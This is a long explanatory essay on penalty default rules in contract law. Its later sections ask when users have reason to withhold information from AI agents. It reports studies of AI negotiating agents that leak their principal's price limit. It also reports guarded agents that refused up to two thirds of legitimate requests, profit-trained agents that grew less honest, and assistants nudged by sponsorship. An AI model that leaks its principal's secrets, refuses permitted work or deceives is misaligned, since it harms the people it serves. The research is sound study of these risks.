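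If many shippers have a lot at stake, the carrier may prefer to withdraw the cheap contract. Suppose 50 of 100 shippers are high-value. The carrier can serve all 100 and earn an average of 40 each, or 4,000 in total. If it serves only the 50 high-value shippers, gives them full cover and takes their whole gain, it earns 90 each, or 4,500. It therefore serves only them, and the low-value shippers have no one to carry their goods.

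A limit on liability could lead the carrier to serve everyone instead of only high-value shippers. Johnston now assumes that shippers dislike risk, so a high-value shipper will pay much less for a contract that leaves part of her loss uncovered. If the limit cuts the carrier's profit on each high-value shipper to 70, serving only those fifty shippers earns it 3,500, which is less than it would earn by serving everyone. Both types of shipper gain when the carrier serves everyone.

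The parties will not reach this result by bargaining. Under a full-liability default, the carrier will refuse to offer the cheap contract, because high-value shippers would then have an alternative. Under a limited-liability default, the carrier would want full liability, but the shippers would object. Johnston concludes that in this case the limit would have to be immutable. This argument for limited liability differs from Ayres and Gertner's because the limit helps shippers by preventing the carrier from sorting them.

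Eric Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, an encyclopedia entry on rules that reduce damages, uses similar reasoning to deny that market power generally favors broad liability. Drawing on a 1992 article by Ayres and Gertner, he argues that the carrier sets damages in the cheap contract below what even a low-value shipper would lose, and so takes too little care of that shipper's goods. This happens under either default, and which default causes the larger loss depends on the mix of shippers and how much their values differ.

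### Insurance, Federal Express and the case reports

Under limited liability, a shipper with much at stake can buy insurance from someone else instead of telling the carrier. As evidence, Johnston cites a case in which a customer accepted a limit on a moving company's liability and bought separate cover from Lloyd's of London. A competitive insurer charges for the risk but has no power to take the rest of the shipper's gain. If such insurance is available, Johnston sees no reason to expect high-value shippers to bargain around a limited default. They will disclose their potential losses to the insurer, but the carrier will still not know which crate needs special care.

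Law professor Richard Epstein drew a different lesson from commercial practice in *Beyond Foreseeability* (1989). According to Johnston, Epstein pointed out that Federal Express and ordinary sellers of goods limit their liability to much less than the law would otherwise impose. He argued that broad liability must be a poor default if firms that use contracts every day keep replacing it.

Johnston replied that this evidence is one-sided. A firm that likes the default doesn't need to write a clause about it, so a search through contract clauses finds only contracts that depart from it. A fair test would also count the contracts that keep the default, and Johnston found many reported cases in which carriers had not limited their liability as Federal Express does. He added that neither count would prove which default is efficient. Some parties may keep a default because they cannot safely bargain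 around it, and others may, for the same reason, choose a replacement that isn't the best one.

The Federal Express contract is also some evidence against Johnston's own argument. Its price varied with the amount of liability the company accepted, so customers could choose from a published list like the one in the example above. A customer with a valuable parcel could buy more cover without explaining her business to someone who would then set her price. Johnston mentions this pricing only to show that such clauses are short and cheap to write, and he does not say how many customers paid for more cover.

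His main evidence is a survey of hundreds of cases, spanning about 120 years, on consequential damages, which are losses such as lost profits that follow indirectly from a breach. He calls the survey incomplete and informal. If a penalty default made people disclose, we would expect claimants to tell the court they had warned the other side that a breach would cause them unusually large losses. He found almost none who did.

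There are good reasons not to read too much into this:

- A disclosure that works leaves little trace in the case reports. The carrier takes better care, or the parties write a special term, and they have nothing to take to court. Johnston himself concedes that litigated cases are not a fair sample.
- For much of the period, courts did not apply the narrow rule that Ayres and Gertner defend. Under the modern American version of *Hadley*, a party that breaks a contract is liable for losses that it had reason to foresee as a probable result of the breach, even if nobody warned it. A shipper who could recover without speaking had less reason to speak. Johnston concedes this as well, though his survey includes years when some courts followed a stricter rule and required the carrier to have accepted the risk, at least tacitly.

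He claims only that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. That is fair, but it means the survey confirms neither his own models nor Ayres and Gertner's.

Claimants rarely report a disclosure, but one did in *Affiliated Foods, Inc. v. Puerto Rico Marine Mgmt., Inc.* (1986), from the District Court of Puerto Rico. In September 1983, a wholesaler in Miami booked sea passage to St. Thomas for about 33,000 pounds of fruit and vegetables. Its agent told the carrier's booking agent that the produce was for a cruise ship docked there and had to arrive on time. The booking agent recommended the faster of two sailings but said he could not guarantee delivery at a specific time or place. Because of a labeling mistake, the produce stayed in San Juan, and the container that reached St. Thomas held only cheese. When the wholesaler opened it, the ship was due to leave at midnight that day. Threatened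 with a lawsuit, the wholesaler flew a new load to the ship's next port, in Aruba, for $13,600.

The carrier refunded the freight and paid for the spoiled produce but refused to pay for the flight, and the court sided with the carrier. The judge reasoned that the carrier had expressly declined to promise timely delivery, and that if it were liable anyway, a customer could add any term to a contract just by mentioning it. Disclosure got the wholesaler no extra cover because the carrier would not accept the risk.

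Johnston writes that the wholesaler told the carrier precisely what a failed delivery would mean. The court's findings are less specific, mentioning the cruise ship and the need for punctuality. The carrier argued that nobody had told its agent about the ship's itinerary, the ship's food stores or the lack of another supplier nearby. The court left open whether the warning would have been enough if the carrier had not turned it down. The wholesaler may not have known how urgent the shipment was either, since its agent didn't know when the ship would sail and left the container unopened from Thursday to Sunday.

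The shipper in this case did speak, and the carrier did not raise its price in response, so the case doesn't illustrate the main danger in Johnston's article. A published tariff fixed the carrier's rates, and the judge saw some merit in the argument that the carrier might therefore have been unable to charge for extra liability. A customer has little to fear from disclosing a risk to a carrier that can't charge more for it, but that carrier also has little reason to accept the risk.

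Contracts that fix damages in advance are much easier to find. Construction contracts often set a daily deduction for delay. In a dispute over a dormitory for New York University's law school, the court held the university to its rate of $2,000 a day, over its objection that this was too low. Johnston thinks most of these clauses serve to avoid uncertain litigation, and he reads them as bargains to reduce liability from a broad default. He adds that broad liability can itself act as a penalty default for risk-averse parties, who can't predict what a court will award and so have a reason to agree on a figure.

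### The tobacco buyer's secret

Johnston also argued that the information-forcing reading of *Hadley* fits badly with the rest of contract law. His leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). In February 1815 a merchant named Organ bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco from Laidlaw & Co. He knew that a treaty had ended the War of 1812, but the seller did not. The seller's agent asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently said nothing. The price soared, the seller took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

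Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a buyer has no duty to share such news. He thought it would be hard to set proper limits on a duty to disclose when both sides had equal access to the information. But neither side may say anything that would mislead the other. The Court sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether Organ had committed fraud.

Johnston asks why a shipper should have to reveal a profitable business plan if a trader like Organ may keep quiet about a treaty. The shipper in an 1868 case needed machinery for a new sawmill in the Pacific Northwest, which would have been the first in its area and might have earned very high profits. Finding that opportunity was more useful to society than hearing about a treaty early, yet a narrow version of *Hadley* would put more pressure to disclose on the sawmill's owner than on Organ. Judge Richard Posner had tried to reconcile the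 two rules by exempting a party's lost profit on the deal itself from the *Hadley* limit, since good bargainers would otherwise have to give away their advantage. Johnston answers that the miller in *Hadley* and the sawmill owner would give away the same kind of advantage by disclosing.

His comparison works well as an argument about incentives, for the same reason that forced disclosure would end the mining company's surveys. But the two rules have different consequences for someone who stays silent. If the law had imposed a duty to disclose in *Laidlaw*, Organ could have lost his bargain by staying silent. Under *Hadley*, a silent miller keeps his contract and his secret, and loses only the right to make the carrier pay for a loss it did not know about. Organ, unlike the miller, was not asking the other party to insure him against anything. So a legal system could consistently let both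 men keep quiet while refusing to make the carrier pay for the miller's undisclosed loss.

### Agreed damages

Johnston's other doctrinal argument concerns liquidated damages, which are sums the parties agree in advance will be owed for a breach. If the law were meant to encourage people with unusual losses to speak up and bargain for protection, he reasons, courts would readily enforce a clause that gave them a large sum. Instead, courts are suspicious of such clauses and, in close cases, strike down as a penalty a sum that looks too high.

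Under *Hadley*, a shipper who has warned the carrier can recover her unusual loss without a liquidated damages clause, which partly resolves this tension. The suspicion toward such clauses matters most when a court requires more than a warning, as in *Affiliated Foods*, or when the loss is hard to prove.

Johnston suggests that the suspicion might even help people disclose. A fully liable carrier saves money by knowing which shafts need extra precaution, so it could afford to reward a high-damage miller for telling it. But low-damage millers would then pretend to have high damages to collect the reward. If the reward is generous agreed damages, a court can discourage the pretense by refusing to enforce a sum that is exaggerated compared with the actual loss. This doesn't work if the reward is a lower price, because striking down the clause afterwards would not take back the discount.

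All of Johnston's arguments for broad liability depend on the parties being able to reduce it. According to Richard Danzig's history of *Hadley*, which Johnston cites, the judges of 1854 wanted to give carriers some protection because Parliament was about to stop them from limiting their liability by contract. If carriers cannot limit their liability, they will charge everyone a price that reflects full liability, and many low-value shippers will not use them. Johnston accepts that the limited rule in *Hadley* may then have been better because it kept the price of carriage down, even if it never led a miller to speak up.

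## What did later theorists and critics make of the objection?

Johnston's shipper stays silent because her carrier has no rivals and would take her gain if it knew how large it was. In *Strategic contractual inefficiency and the optimal choice of legal rules*, Ayres and Gertner (1992) extended their own analysis to that kind of market. Their results support neither the rule in *Hadley* nor broad liability as a general answer.

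### Market power and small costs

Even if replacing the default cost nothing, a carrier with market power would make its low-priced contract worse, as in Johnston's menu example. Eliminating negotiation costs therefore does not remove the waste.

When one party has private information, a bad default can do far more harm than the cost of writing a clause to replace it, even when that cost is small. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, recalls that scholars used to think the harm could not exceed that cost, so little depended on the choice of default. Suppose a new clause would create a gain of 10. The carrier doesn't know how much the shipper values the clause, so it can capture only 3 of that gain and she keeps 7. If drafting the clause costs the carrier 4, it won't write it, and the two of them lose a net gain of 6. The shipper could offer to pay for the drafting, but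 then the carrier would learn how much she wants the clause.

The 1992 article identified six legal regimes, some default and some mandatory, each best at some level of contracting costs. Ayres and Gertner admitted that the choice among them depends on "subtle pieces of information that lawmakers are unlikely to know." Johnston may be right that broad liability is usually easier to bargain around, but a lawmaker would need to know more than that to choose a regime.

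### When disclosure costs more than it is worth

Limited liability can be the worse default even when market power is not a concern. Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell found this with a 1991 model that, like Ayres and Gertner's first one, assumes a shipper can disclose without fear of exploitation. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, summarizes two ways it can happen. High-damage shippers may find it too expensive to speak up, so the carrier takes too little care of their goods. Or they may speak up as intended, but spend more on negotiating than the information is worth to everyone together.

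The millers from the competitive model can illustrate both. Their costs and risks are unchanged, but now 40 of every 100 millers are high-damage. The table gives the total cost of 100 shipments, including negotiation and uncompensated losses.

| Cost of negotiating, per miller | Limited liability | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,920 | 4,020 |
| 40 | 5,320 | 4,920 |
| 60 | 5,800 | 4,920 |

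If negotiating costs 5, the millers separate under either default, and limited liability is slightly cheaper because fewer of them have to negotiate.

When negotiating costs 40, high-damage millers still speak up under limited liability, because each saves 12 by doing so. The default therefore draws out the information it was meant to, but the forty millers together spend 1,600 on negotiating. Under full liability, nobody would negotiate and the carrier would take extra precaution with every shaft, which wastes only 1,200 on the low-damage ones.

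At 60, nobody speaks under either default. A carrier with limited liability then takes only basic precautions with every shaft, including the forty that needed more.

### Adler's uncertain losses

Johnston's objection needs a carrier with market power. Adler found a reason for silence that survives perfect competition.

Adler questioned the earlier models' assumption that each type of shipper knows what a breach will cost her. In practice, she knows only how likely various losses are. Adler imagines that the miller in *Hadley* had a mechanic working on the mill while the shaft was on its way. The delay would then cost the miller profits only if the mechanic failed.

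In Adler's example, a failed delivery gives a low-cost shipper a 60% chance of losing $100 in profits and a high-cost shipper a 90% chance of losing $200. "Low-cost" and "high-cost" refer to what each shipper costs the carrier. The default caps damages at $100, so for each failed delivery the low-cost shipper will claim $60 on average and the high-cost shipper $90. The high-cost shipper is therefore more expensive to serve even under the cap, whereas in the earlier models a cap made the two types equally expensive.

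If she asks for full cover, the carrier will realize she is a high-cost shipper, because a low-cost shipper has no use for it. The carrier will then charge her for the second $100 and for her higher chance of losing the first. Competition will not remove the extra charge, because it reflects the higher cost of serving her.

Some further numbers, not Adler's, show when this keeps her silent. Suppose carriage costs $10, one delivery in ten fails, $7 of extra care would halve the failure rate, and five shippers in every hundred are high-cost.

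| High-cost shipper | Price | Average loss she bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, damages capped at $100 | $16.15 | $9.00 | $25.15 |
| Discloses, gets full cover and extra care | $26.00 | $0 | $26.00 |

Extra care would reduce her average loss from $18 to $9, leaving her $2 better off after she pays for it. But she gets a subsidy of $2.85 by staying in the pool, because the low-cost shippers pay more than their own claims cost. So she stays silent even if speaking is free. If a delivery fails and she loses $200, she claims $100 and does not mention the rest.

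Adler considered whether the carrier could investigate claims to find out each shipper's type. He thought this would be prohibitively expensive and that the carrier could never stop, because high-cost shippers would start hiding again as soon as it did.

The subsidy also makes behavior hard to predict. Suppose forty of a hundred shippers are high-cost. The pooled price is then $17.20, and silence costs a high-cost shipper a total of $26.20, so she would do better to disclose. But each high-cost shipper who discloses lowers the pooled price for those who stay silent. Once ten have disclosed, the pooled price is $17 and the other thirty have nothing to gain by disclosing. The model does not determine which ten will disclose, and the shippers cannot coordinate because they cannot see each other's contracts. As a result, carriers may set the wrong price.

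To predict all this, a lawmaker would need to know the whole range of losses each type might suffer and how likely each loss is. Adler compares this to asking Americans about men's heights. Many could guess the average, but few would know what share of men are taller than six feet five inches.

Adler concluded that broad liability is preferable more often than earlier writers had thought, though not always. If high-cost shippers will stay silent anyway, it is better to make the carrier liable for their whole loss, because the carrier will then take more care on average.

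He also considered a default that would remove the subsidy. The law could award every silent shipper the average loss of a low-cost shipper, here $60, whatever she actually lost. A silent high-cost shipper would then pay $16 and bear $12 of her own losses, for a total of $28, so she would rather disclose and pay $26. But a fixed award lets a shipper who would have lost nothing profit by inventing a breach or exaggerating a minor delivery mistake. A shipper who does suffer a loss may receive too little, which matters if she can't afford the risk.

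### How much of the *Hadley* rule survives

Bebchuk and Shavell (1999), in *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information*, called Adler's model a natural extension of their own. They still recommended the *Hadley* rule where a minority of buyers value performance much more than ordinary buyers do.

In Adler's setting, the two parts of that condition have opposite effects. Being in a small minority makes silence more attractive, because a high-cost shipper gets a larger subsidy when nearly everyone else in the pool is low-cost. She gets $2.85 if five shippers in a hundred are high-cost, but only $1.80 if forty are. Having much more at stake makes her speak. If she had a 90% chance of losing $1,000 instead of $200, extra care would be worth a net $38 to her, while the subsidy would still be $2.85. Adler's argument therefore matters most when a shipper's stakes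 are only moderately unusual, and a miller whose whole business has stopped would probably still speak up.

Adler also applied his argument to people who are likely to break a contract and unable to pay for the harm. Like the athlete with the hidden injury, they would be less attractive partners if they disclosed the risk. He thought a penalty default might give them some reason to disclose it without removing their reason to hide it. Apart from *Hadley*, he knew of no fully developed proposal for a penalty default that would efficiently separate different types of party.

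### Posner's complaint and Ayres's answer

Eric Posner (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades*, thought this growing list of factors showed that the whole approach had stalled. To choose between limited and full liability, a court would have to know the cost of bargaining, how much buyers' valuations vary, the seller's market power and how much better the seller would perform if it knew more. Nobody had collected that information, and Posner doubted that anyone could. Models give clear advice only if they leave these factors out, and that advice is probably wrong.

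Posner thought the same problem affects how courts read ambiguous words. Suppose a contract calls for "chicken," and the seller delivers tough stewing chickens to a buyer who wanted young broilers. A court might give the word the meaning most traders would intend, or it might choose a meaning most would not intend, so that traders write more precisely next time. He argued that the choice depends on the same unknown quantities as the choice in *Hadley*.

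Ayres accepted much of this. Before Posner wrote, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had told Ayres that lawmakers who read the 1992 article should feel free to stop pursuing efficiency. Ayres and Gertner had answered that any other theory of social welfare would run into similar complexity. Ayres now added that disproving an old certainty is useful even if nothing equally certain replaces it. He also denied that lawmakers can never tell which default is better. Many defaults are nearly as good as their alternatives, he wrote, but lawmakers can still pick the better one where the most is at stake.

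That is reasonable if the contests are close because the two rules would produce similar results. But a contest can also look close because nobody has the data, and then a lawmaker might make a large mistake without noticing.

Ayres's two best examples do not involve the fear Johnston described. One is the zero-quantity rule, and the other is a default that makes an insurer or a car dealer tell customers what the law is, a disclosure that does not reveal how much the business values the deal. His third example, a rule that retailers recover no lost profits unless the contract states a sum, does involve that fear, because stating the sum could expose a dealer's markup.

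Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, also questions the insurance example. Courts read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it, which should encourage insurers to write clearly. Boardman calls this incentive weak, because insurers don't mind a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and that customers pay for. If vague wording about floods costs every insurer $20 per policy, for example, they can all raise their premiums by $20. Boardman expects similar problems with penalty defaults in standard consumer contracts. The miller in *Hadley* couldn't pass on his loss this way, because the carrier's other customers would not pay for his idle mill.

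Ayres and Gertner had also broadened their own theory by then. In a 1999 article, "Majoritarian vs. Minoritarian Defaults," they identified five factors that can favor a default most parties would not have chosen. They also described what they called the iron law of default inertia, which holds that more parties keep a term when it is the default than would ask for it under a different default. Inertia makes silence harder to interpret. A shipper who keeps a low cap on damages may be hiding something, or she may never have gotten around to changing it.

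### What the evidence can show

Geis (2005), in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, tried to supply some of the numbers that Posner thought unobtainable. He estimated how buyers' valuations are spread, using marketing research on how much they would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a piece of pound cake and an ergonomic pen. In simulations that combined these estimates with assumptions about the other factors, the *Hadley* rule did better than full liability for all three products.

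Geis's model assumes perfect competition, and he warned that the result might change if sellers had market power. He added that the *Hadley* rule loses its advantage if high-value buyers are much more likely than others to suffer consequential losses, the situation Adler described. The same is true if high-value buyers face much higher negotiating costs, or if most of the benefit of better-targeted care goes to low-value buyers.

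His study shows that researchers can measure at least one of Posner's variables. It is weaker evidence about carriers and mills, because few people who buy a can of Coca-Cola would lose profits if it didn't arrive. He also assumes, without observing it, that buyers disclose when the model predicts they will.

Geis found few earlier empirical studies of the *Hadley* rule, among them Danzig's history of the case, Epstein's work on commercial practice and Johnston's survey of reported decisions. No laboratory or field experiment appears to have placed people under a penalty default and measured how many disclose what they know. The theory's central prediction, that a harsh enough default will make an informed party speak, therefore still rests mainly on models.

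### Are there any penalty defaults?

In 2003, Posner wrote that courts use a mix of majoritarian and penalty defaults. In 2006, he published "There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law" in the *Florida State University Law Review* (volume 33, issue 3), alongside a reply from Ayres, "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults." Maskin set aside what the law does and asked whether penalty defaults have a theoretical justification in "On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules," published in the same issue. Ayres understood Maskin to be claiming that they are not efficient.

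Whether a rule counts as a penalty default depends partly on whose point of view one takes, though the label doesn't change what the silent party stands to lose. If most millers have a spare shaft, the limit in *Hadley* is a majoritarian default that also happens to put pressure on a minority. The zero-quantity rule is harder to explain this way, but a skeptic could still call it a requirement for an enforceable contract rather than a gap-filling term.

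### When disclosure pays

The articles differ from one another more than their models do. In each model, the informed party compares what she gains by speaking with what she loses. Let G be the amount that disclosure adds to the joint gain, s her share of that amount, R the benefit she gets from silence at someone else's expense, and c the cost of opting out of the default. She discloses if sG − R is greater than c. The table applies this condition to four of the examples, with illustrative numbers for each.

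| Example | G | s | R | sG − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing carriers, limited liability, certain losses | 52 | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| Competing carriers, full liability, certain losses | 52 | 1 | 85.50 | −33.50 |
| Johnston's single carrier, with extra care available | 4.20 | 0 | 36 | −36 |
| Competing carriers, capped liability, uncertain losses | 2 | 1 | 2.85 | −0.85 |

Competition matters because it lets her keep the gain from better care. Competition alone is not enough, as the second and fourth examples show. It isn't necessary either, since she can also keep part of the gain when a single carrier publishes a price for extra care.

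Disclosure is more likely when the carrier can verify the loss, because the shipper then profits less from silence. R. Adler's high-cost shipper profits from silence only because the carrier cannot tell, even after paying her claim, how likely she was to suffer a loss. If the carrier could find out cheaply, it could charge her accordingly next time.

Making the default easier to replace reduces c, but in the last three examples she would stay silent even if c were zero. A lawmaker who does this will therefore get parties who found negotiating too expensive to state their terms, but not those who profit from silence.

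## When does a person have reason to withhold from an AI that works for them?

In the contract models, the person who stays silent is dealing with someone whose interests conflict with hers. The shipper hides the value of her cargo because the carrier would charge her more if it knew. An AI agent should act in its user's interest, so it isn't obvious what the user could gain by withholding information from it.

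The condition for disclosure, sG − R > c, supports this doubt. If the agent wants only what she wants, she keeps everything that a better-informed agent can add (s = 1), and silence gains her nothing at anyone else's expense (R = 0). Her only reason to withhold is then the trouble of answering, c.

### Costless messages and shared payoffs

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a game in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't check it. They showed that the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth, and that the receiver learns more from messages when the two sides' preferences are closer.

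Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room. The price that best balances comfort and cost for her is somewhere between $100 and $300, and the agent treats every price in that range as equally likely. If the agent would choose the same room as she would, she tells it her price and it books that room.

Now suppose the agent's provider earns a commission, so the agent always spends $20 more than it thinks the user's ideal is. A user whose ideal is $200 would then say $180. An agent that expected this would add more than $20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But she can still say truthfully whether her ideal is below or above $240. If she says "below," the agent assumes the average of that range, $170, and books a room at $190. If she says "above," it books one at $290. Since her ideal is $200, she prefers the $190 room and has no reason to lie.

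The table shows how much she can credibly say as the conflict grows. The figures are illustrative and assume that both sides dislike large misses much more than small ones.

| The agent overspends by | What the user can credibly tell it |
|---|---|
| $0 | Her exact figure |
| $5 | One of four ranges, divided at $180, $240 and $280 |
| $20 | Below or above $240 |
| $50 or more | Nothing |

The first row is part of the definition of the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose lead author, Hadfield-Menell, later compared contracts with AI. A human and a robot receive identical payoffs, but only the human knows what earns them. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and learns from what she does. Because they share the payoff, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either goal separately.

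Communication can still go wrong when payoffs are shared. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game of this kind, the pair does better when the human chooses her signals to teach and the robot takes them literally than when the human behaves plainly and the robot assumes she is teaching. An agent can therefore do worse by reading more into an answer than the person put there.

But identical payoffs are an assumption of the model, and it may not hold for real assistants. A company runs the assistant, the assistant may talk to other people, someone keeps the record, and several users may share one system. Any of these can leave a person worse off for answering truthfully. The evidence below is mostly about that risk, and therefore about the motive to withhold. None of the studies counted how many people withheld something from their own agent.

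### Advertisements and commissions

Some providers already earn money from what users might buy. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed the official documentation of the main assistants. ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to eligible users on its Free and Go plans. Perplexity lets users buy products directly, though its help page says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. The survey found cautious, clearly labeled advertising and no public documentation of a live system that auctions places inside the text of an answer.

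These arrangements give providers an interest in sales, but they don't show that any provider uses a stated budget against the user. To see why a user might still fear this, suppose a shopping assistant earns a 5% commission. A user says she would pay up to $200 for headphones, though a $120 pair would suit her equally well. Steering her to a $200 pair earns the provider an extra $4 and costs her an extra $80. If the seller could also set a different price for each customer, it could charge her more for the $120 pair.

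She may not need to hide her budget to protect herself. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. In every model, a user instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations. As the title suggests, the user can ask for a table comparing the options, in which the $120 headphones would appear next to the $200 pair. This remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products, and a user has to suspect the bias before she will think of asking.

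### What a negotiating agent gives away

Even a loyal agent can cost a buyer money if what she tells it reaches the seller. She then loses her informational rent, which is what she gains from the seller not knowing the most she would pay.

People do tell agents their prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for its San Francisco staff, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers. NDTV reports that Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, their price, and how their agent should negotiate. They had little reason for caution, since they had volunteered, were trading with coworkers, and each had a $100 budget from Anthropic. The case shows how much information a negotiating agent asks for, but it is poor evidence of what people would disclose if their own savings were at stake.

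Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could work out a buyer's limit from how her AI agent shops. Each agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking to an AI seller for up to four turns. Half of the agents received one of six maximum budgets, between $50 and $500, and strict orders to keep it secret. The other half received only a description of the buyer, such as a graduate student who needed headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers had assigned each description one of the same six budgets without telling the agent. A separate AI then read each conversation and estimated the most that the buyer would pay.

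Across 720 conversations, giving the agent a secret number was safer than giving it a description. For every extra $100 in the assigned budget, the estimate of that budget rose by about $100 when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret number. The estimates were off by an average of $48 with descriptions and $92 with numbers.

The descriptions revealed the budget because the agents shopped as the people described would. The student's agent debated whether better headphones were worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and did not object to a price of $399.99. When the researchers removed jobs, hobbies and other personal details from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $93 for every $100. A user who describes herself to avoid naming a budget may therefore reveal more than one who names it and asks the agent to keep it secret.

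An important weakness of this experiment is that Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader, and no consumer supplied the "true" budgets. The result may partly mean that one model associates the same prices with the same kinds of people. Even within the experiment, three different descriptions of a $300 buyer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The reader could be completely wrong about the budget of a real consultant who is thrifty. The seller also worked from a fixed price list and never saw the estimates, so nobody paid more because of them.

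In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much a principal could lose if an agent revealed the principal's limit. Agents negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal against a scripted opponent. Liu scored each agreement from 0, for a deal exactly at the principal's limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could reach. A careful agent that followed fixed rules scored 0.70 on average. When Liu had the same agent state the principal's limit in one added sentence, its score fell to 0.

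The size of that fall follows from the design, because Liu programmed the opponent to offer exactly the limit once it heard it and then to hold firm, but the design did not determine how often the models revealed the limit. Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, revealed it in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. Nearly all of them revealed it more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. In one case, a customer would accept no less than a $145 credit from her internet provider, which had offered $140. Her agent, which ran on the model with the best overall score, asked for $165 but added that anything below $145 would lead to a formal complaint. The provider settled at $145.

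Making agents more guarded has its own cost. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models as representatives of a principal whose opponent probed for secrets. Nine of them leaked in 12% of conversations and wrongly refused a legitimate request in 14%. Three others leaked in only 3%, but refused legitimate requests in 67%, such as a request to summarize the principal's own notes. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for consumers.)

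A leaked price limit hurts only if the other side exploits it, and current AI negotiators are bad at this. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and salt. In one condition, the seller knew the buyer's limit, while the buyer knew only the range in which the seller's limit lay. The buyers still took between 58% and 70% of the gain from trade, although theory predicts that the seller should do better. This happened because the informed sellers conceded toward the buyers' ambitious opening offers.

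Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over several issues at once. Agents that knew the other side's preferences described them accurately but did not reliably get better deals.

Relying on this would be risky. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that training agents for profit made them better at bargaining and less honest. A business that negotiates thousands of times a day has good reason to train its agent or write a simple rule like Liu's opponent.

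Hiding limits from the other side can also prevent a trade. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 5, over an item that was worth 41.4 to the buyer and cost the seller 35. Each agent knew only its own figure and that some price would benefit both. The seller opened at 70, the buyer offered 32, and they did not trade, losing a joint gain of 6.4.

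### Chats as evidence

A user may also keep something from an assistant because someone else could read the conversation later. Suppose a manager wants a letter ending a supply contract, and the assistant won't draft it until she gives her reason. The contract allows termination only for late delivery, but her real reason is a cheaper offer from another supplier. The assistant would write a better letter if it knew this, but if the supplier sues, her answer could become evidence against her company.

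American courts generally treat prompts and outputs like emails and other electronic records, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a law firm's survey of the rulings. A party to a lawsuit must hand over relevant records that it controls, and a user who can log in and export her chat history probably controls it. Katten expects no protection from disclosure when people who aren't lawyers use AI for ordinary business and nobody anticipates a lawsuit, so the supplier could probably obtain the manager's answer.

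Deleting a conversation may not erase the record of it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The district judge upheld the order.

Two protections can apply once people are preparing for litigation. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Courts have recently disagreed about how these protections apply when someone who isn't a lawyer consults an AI.

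The best-known ruling is *United States v. Heppner*, issued by the federal court in Manhattan in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) recounts that FBI agents seized devices containing 31 documents the defendant had made with Claude. He said he had entered information from his lawyer and had made the documents to discuss his case with counsel.

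Judge Rakoff found no privilege for three reasons, according to Dechert's *Ask AI, Lose Privilege?* (2026). The defendant had not been communicating with a lawyer. The conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose them to others, including government authorities. And his lawyer had not told him to use Claude, so his use of it didn't count as seeking legal advice for the purposes of privilege. Rakoff also denied work-product protection, because the documents did not come from the lawyer or reflect the lawyer's strategy.

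In June 2026, a judge of the Texas Business Court took a different view in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. He read the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, a principal of the plaintiff company, and protected most of them as work product. The Texas rule covers material that a party prepares for litigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved. But he ordered a few pages disclosed, and the company had to say which documents from the case it had shared with ChatGPT.

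National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Privilege requires confidentiality, which an AI company's right to disclose chats can defeat. But a party loses work-product protection only by showing the material to its opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will get it. Typing the material into ChatGPT does neither. Federal courts in Michigan and Colorado took the same view earlier in 2026. These are all trial-court rulings, so other judges may disagree.

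Lawyers' own prompts are safer from disclosure. Federal courts in California protected them in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Concord v. Anthropic*, but ruled that the parties gave up that protection where they relied on the results in their court filings.

An employer may see the record even if no opponent does. Katten advises companies to include AI tools in the notices that tell staff to preserve documents for a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice may review what its employees told an assistant, including complaints about the company.

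The prosecution was able to read the great deal that the defendant in *Heppner* had shared with his assistant. His case shows that candor can hurt a user, but not that other users have become more careful. The manager can protect herself without lying by telling the assistant what the letter should say and not why she wants it. If the assistant insists on a reason, she will probably answer evasively or write the letter herself.

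### When several people instruct one system

The discussion so far has assumed that each agent has one principal. When several people determine how a system behaves, each may want to distort what the system learns about them, even if no outsider will ever see their answers.

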